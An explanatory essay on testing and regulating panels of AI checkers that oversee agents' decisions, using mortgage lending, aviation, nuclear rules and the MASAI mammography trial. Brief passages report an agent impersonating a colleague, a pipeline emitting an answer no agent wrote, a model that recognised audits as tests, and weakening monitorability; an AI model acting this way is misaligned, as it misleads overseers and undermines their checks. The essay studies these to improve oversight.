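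US and European aviation regulators require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, but they generally let manufacturers choose how to meet these requirements. Airbus uses flight computers from different suppliers with different software. Each of the Boeing 777's three main flight computers contains processors of three different makes.

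There is little direct evidence on how much safety this diversity adds. Catastrophic failures are too rare for researchers to compare aircraft or reactors with and without it, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still fail together. DO-178B, a 1992 guide that aviation regulators accepted for certifying software, states that the protection from dissimilar programs usually can't be measured. The drawbacks are easier to identify. Engineers have to design, test and maintain a second system, which can also trigger unnecessary shutdowns. In 2023 the NRC widened its policy on digital systems to let plants use risk analysis to justify other protections against shared failures.

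### Should the law act before the evidence is in?

One argument for early rules is that harm can occur while regulators wait. US nuclear regulators debated failures of automatic shutdown for more than a decade before the events at Salem led them to finish the rule. AI agents already act with little human review, and some of their mistakes can't be undone.

Rules can also create demand for evidence. Without a legal duty, a lender has little reason to publish how often its checkers approve bad loans. Much of the current work on European standards for overseeing AI exists because the AI Act requires oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that delay also does harm, because the first standards will set interpretations that are hard to reverse. If researchers don't produce measurements in time, the drafters will have to write the standards without them.

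That is also an argument against legislating too soon. Denmark required two auditors for about 75 years, and a law requiring three AI checkers could last just as long, even if later research showed that three was the wrong number. The postponement of the AI Act's duties shows another problem. Companies had to prepare for requirements before they had standards explaining how to meet them.

Compulsory checks can also turn into box-ticking. The hospital's rule got a second nurse to take part but did not make the check independent, probably because an independent check takes more effort and looks the same on a form. Kaptein and colleagues expect similar problems when people approve agents' actions, since a reviewer with too much to read and too little time may provide only "a rubber stamp".

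A rule might also lead everyone to use the same few checkers. If only two or three companies could afford to have their checkers certified, most lenders would buy from them, and if one panel wrongly rejected an applicant, others would probably make the same mistake. The job-market simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues illustrates this risk. A law could instead encourage new suppliers, as supporters of joint audits hope, but it would have to be designed to do so.

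The experience of auditors, nurses and engineers suggests that laws shouldn't start by setting the number of checks. The nuclear rule is a more useful model because it specifies the failure that the second system must survive. An equivalent rule for lending might be that one forged document must not be enough to release a loan. Regulators can't yet reliably verify that a group of AI agents meets such a requirement, but they could already require lenders to record each checker's verdict before it sees the others', the evidence behind that verdict, and what later happened to the loan. These records would cost much less than extra checkers and would show whether the checkers make the same mistakes. If the law also had an expiry date, legislators would have to look at the results before renewing it.

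## How could a pattern be tested before a law requires it?

Regulators and researchers could test a pattern in four stages before a legislature makes it compulsory. Each stage is closer to real decisions than the one before, but it becomes harder to tell which verdicts were right.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparison | Several patterns judge the same old files, which have known answers | Which pattern makes fewer errors on those files | Whether future files will be similar, or how staff and applicants will react |
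| Planted errors | Testers insert faults into the normal flow of work | Whether checkers catch those faults under working conditions | How often they miss faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Silent running | Checkers judge live files, but their verdicts have no effect | Cost, delay, and how often checkers disagree with current decisions | What happens when people act on the verdicts |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Chance determines which files or branches use the pattern first | The effect on real outcomes | Failures too rare to occur during the trial, and effects that appear only when every lender uses the pattern |

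### A fair comparison in the laboratory

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that three checkers must vote on every mortgage. The laboratory stage would compare that panel with other patterns, including the panel's best member working alone. All of them would need to receive the same information, which the two systems in Drammeh's test of incident response did not.

The test should also give each pattern the same amount of computing. Three checkers use about three times as much as one, so the single checker should get three times as many tokens, which it could use to reason for longer or to answer several times. Otherwise the panel might do better only because it used more computing.

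Using the same files for every pattern makes the test smaller. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, which works equally well for two patterns. Let d be the share of files on which exactly one pattern is right, and Δ the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of files needed is about

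n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

If two patterns run on the same files and their accuracy differs by five percentage points, the test needs about 780 files when exactly one pattern is right on 25% of them. It needs about 310 when exactly one is right on 10%. If each pattern ran on separate files, the test would need about 1,800 in total for patterns that are right 80% and 85% of the time.

This calculation should be done separately for good and bad proposals, because a pattern may approve fewer bad ones just by blocking more of everything. Testers can adjust each pattern on a practice set until it blocks, say, 5% of good proposals, then compare how many bad ones each pattern approves on new files. They can also use the practice set to choose the best single checker and, as Li and Hai did, to estimate how strongly the checkers' errors correlate. The new files should be unpublished, since models may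 have been trained on public test questions.

The testers should also publish their analysis plan before they see any verdicts. Earlier data on web agents had suggested that checkers are more likely to accept a failed attempt at a task if other agents succeeded at it. Li predicted in writing that the same would hold for software bugs, but the opposite happened. As the share of other agents that fixed a bug rose from none to all, false acceptance fell by 38 to 48 points. Without the written prediction, a researcher could easily have presented this result as the expected one. Li kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm its date, as they should be able to when the evidence is for a law.

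### How many bad cases are enough?

No voting rule can correct a joint failure, in which every checker approves the same bad proposal. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of bad cases. A test with 1,000 bad cases would produce, on average, about 2.5 joint failures if their errors were independent and 50 if they always missed the same cases. If the correlation between their errors (phi) were 0.391, the average in Kohli's panel of nine models, the test would produce about 21.

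A thousand bad cases are enough to tell these situations apart, but a hundred are too few. With a hundred cases and a phi of 0.391, a test would produce 2.1 joint failures on average, and one test in eight would produce none.

It takes far more cases to show that joint failures are very rare. If they occur at rate q, the probability of seeing none in n bad cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% when n reaches about 30,000. A test with 30,000 bad cases and no joint failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each joint failure in the test raises the number of cases needed.

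| Rate that the test must rule out | Bad cases needed with no joint failures | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If one mortgage proposal in 20 is bad, a lender would have to collect 600,000 files to find 30,000 bad ones. Even then, a panel with a true joint failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through them without a joint failure. The cases must also differ in substance. If testers make 30,000 files by changing the names on a hundred forgeries, the test is closer to one with a hundred cases.

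Counting errors therefore can't show that a pattern has the very low failure rate people might want for irreversible decisions. Small pilots don't solve the problem, since the Ringelmann study found that they poorly predict how mixed teams behave.

### Planted errors and silent running

Lenders don't know about most of the errors in their files, so testers can add errors of their own. They might change the salary on a payslip so it no longer matches the bank statements, send the file through the normal process, and stop the loan before any money is paid out. Song's planted errors and Anthropic's substituted commands worked similarly.

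Errors in long runs tend to enter early, so testers should plant some of theirs early too. They should leave the contradicting evidence elsewhere in the file and record whether the checker uses it. Some faults are wrong actions rather than false figures. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

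A test should also include infrastructure failures. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Testers can plant only the errors they can imagine, so a checker that catches 95% of planted errors, even varied ones, may catch a smaller share of natural ones.

Silent running uses the lender's real mix of files. The checkers judge each one, but software hides their verdicts from staff, and the lender decides using its existing process. The lender learns what the checkers cost, how long they take and how many files they would send to a person.

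To find out which decisions were right, the lender should have people review the disagreements and a random sample of the files where the checkers and the existing decision agree. Without that sample, it will miss shared errors. Suppose the checkers agree with the existing decision on 9,000 of 10,000 files. If a careful review of 300 of those finds no mistakes, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 9,000 are wrong, which could still mean almost 90 bad decisions.

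Loan outcomes provide more evidence, but slowly and unevenly. A default may mean that the lender approved a bad loan, although some sound loans also default through bad luck. Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so false rejections stay hidden unless someone reassesses a sample of refusals.

### Randomised trials and the example of breast screening

Silent running can't show whether staff will stop reading files carefully once they know that three checkers have approved them. To test that, the lender has to let some real decisions depend on the new pattern. It can assign files at random to the old or new process and compare the results.

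If staff can't easily switch between two processes, the lender can use a stepped introduction, adding the new process branch by branch in random order. This design needs more files, because files from the same branch resemble each other. If the correlation between files is 0.01, then 200 files from one branch carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.01), or about 67, independent ones. This is the effective-votes formula applied to files instead of checkers. The analysis must also separate the pattern's effect from changes over time, such as a rise in interest rates.

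Researchers have already tested a change in the number of checkers in a large randomised trial of breast screening. According to Lund University, two radiologists read each mammogram in traditional screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

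*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a better measure than the number of cancers detected, because some detected cancers would never have caused harm.

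| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If we treat "no cancer" as the proposal, the false acceptance rate was 19.5% with AI support and 26.2% without it, and the false rejection rate was 1.5% in both groups.

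The trial had a non-inferiority design, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The researchers set the margin at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The measured ratio of the new rate to the old was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the new arrangement passed, but narrowly. The interval also includes 1, so chance could explain what Kamal Kant Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, describes as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. Earlier analyses of the trial found that radiologists had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers were detected.

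A law on AI checkers could borrow several features of this design. The researchers compared the new arrangement with existing practice, chose an outcome that matters to patients, and decided in advance how much worse the new arrangement could perform and still be acceptable. Such trials must also be large. The main result here depends on interval cancers, and there were only about 175 among more than 100,000 women.

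The trial doesn't show that one checker is as good as two, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and the researchers changed both the number of readers and the marking of suspicious areas at once. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* notes that no other randomised trial of AI-supported screening had reported results. The final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined.

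### When the worker changes

In three years, a lender would probably replace its worker several times. Each replacement can change a checker's error rates, even if the checker stays the same.

Li tested this with 35 public versions of one coding agent. The versions used different models and settings, and each had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three checkers read each proposed fix without running it and judged whether it worked. The right answers came from automatic tests.

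| Checker | False acceptance for the median agent | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

The checkers were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent. On the same bugs, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands. Stronger agents' failures may look more convincing, but the study did not establish the cause.

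Some "failed" fixes may have been correct, because the automatic tests aren't perfect. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failed fixes that at least two checkers had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23.4% of them. It didn't dispute results more often for stronger agents, so test errors don't seem to explain the pattern. No person has reviewed the fixes yet.

Correcting for a checker's known error rates doesn't solve the problem if those rates come from the old worker. Suppose a checker approves 80% of good mortgage proposals and 40% of the old worker's bad ones. The standard correction estimates the share of good proposals as

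(share approved − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40)

The lender then installs a new worker, and the checker approves 60% of its bad proposals. If half of the new worker's proposals are good, the checker approves 70% of them overall, and the formula overestimates the good share as 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. In Li's data, this kind of correction made 59 of 60 comparisons between agent versions worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

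Majority voting among the three checkers didn't remove the problem either. In a separate test with customer-service conversations, requiring approval from three of four checkers helped because the checkers erred in different directions.

In that test, GPT-6 Sol also rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at serving a shop's customers, while the benchmark's scoring put GPT-4o 9 points worse. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, and the checker frequently cited this when it rejected conversations. The benchmark's scoring depended only on whether the final database was correct. Lawmakers would similarly have to decide what counts as a bad decision before they measured anything. A mortgage decision might count as bad because the applicant can't afford the loan, or because the lender skipped a required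 step.

A checker's certificate should therefore name the versions of both the worker and the checker, and lapse when either changes significantly. Rerunning the checker on old files would reveal changes in the checker but not new kinds of mistakes by the worker, so someone has to label a sample of the new worker's output. A quick retest will catch only large changes. With 80 labelled tasks, Li's estimates of the difference between two agents had intervals about 15 points wide, and adding the checkers' verdicts narrowed them by only 5%.

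Repeating a trial like MASAI for every new model would be impossible. A more realistic plan would be to repeat the laboratory and planted-error stages after each major change, keep auditing live decisions, and run randomised trials only when the pattern itself changes.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The writer objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

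These results come from tests of a model's own conduct, not from models checking loans, so the effect on a panel is unknown. The greater risk may be that a worker behaves well during certification and worse afterwards. Silent running on live files reduces this risk because the worker has no artificial scenario to recognise. Files with planted errors should look like ordinary files and arrive through the same channel.

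Even an honest test may go out of date quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Like Li's results, this suggests that a checker's record with one generation of workers may not hold for the next.

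### Regulatory sandboxes

Such trials could take place in the regulatory sandboxes set up under the EU's AI Act, where a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* explains that this can include testing in real-world conditions where appropriate. A lender could use a sandbox for silent running or a randomised trial.

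Few sandboxes exist. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one by August 2, 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had one running in August 2025, while sixteen countries had announced no plans. The Spanish sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, according to the law firm CMS. They also allow the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. Smaller companies will have priority access to it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

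The common rules have been slow too. The EU AI Act's *Article 58* requires the Commission to set them so that countries' approaches don't diverge. They were still a draft on March 6, 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that authorities may have unequal resources and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox.

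In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general, not only those for AI. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on December 4 member states agreed on common principles and noted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

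A sandbox is designed to help a company bring a product to market, not to find out which pattern works best. Companies that volunteer may have unusually good systems, and a dozen unrelated products can't be compared. To produce evidence for a law, several lenders would need to test the same patterns on the same hidden cases, and the regulator would need to publish the failures as well as the successes.

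### A named pattern or a measured limit?

After such trials, a legislature could require a pattern, such as "three checkers from different companies must vote". Or it could set an error limit, such as "the system must approve no more than 5% of bad proposals and block no more than 5% of good ones", and let lenders choose how to meet it.

A pattern named in law is easy to follow and inspect. If the law requires three checkers, a small lender can buy them and an inspector can count them. But the lender would comply even if all three made the same mistakes, and it would have to keep paying for them even if one better checker made fewer errors.

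An error limit is closer to what the public needs, but someone has to measure the error rate. In a test with 1,000 bad cases, a system could wrongly accept at most 38 and still show with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate is below 5%. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass this test about 94% of the time, but one with a rate of 4% would pass only about 41% of the time. With 100 bad cases, a system could wrongly accept only one, and the 3% system would fail four times out of five. Lenders would therefore need either large tests or checkers with error rates well below the limit.

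An average can also hide a serious weakness in one group. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 bad cases involve salaried applicants and 100 involve self-employed ones. A system that misses 2% of the first group and 20% of the second misses 38 in total, so it passes. The regulator would need a separate limit for each important group, and enough cases in each to test it. It would also have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers would tune their checkers to the test.

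The two kinds of rule can work together. An error limit suits common mistakes, which a regulator can count. A structural requirement, such as confirming income with a source other than the applicant, is more practical for failures too rare to count. The regulator could also publish a list of patterns that have met the limit in trials. A small lender that used one with the same models and similar files would not have to test 1,000 bad cases itself, and a lender with a better pattern could still prove that it works. Each entry would need an expiry date, because new workers can make new mistakes.
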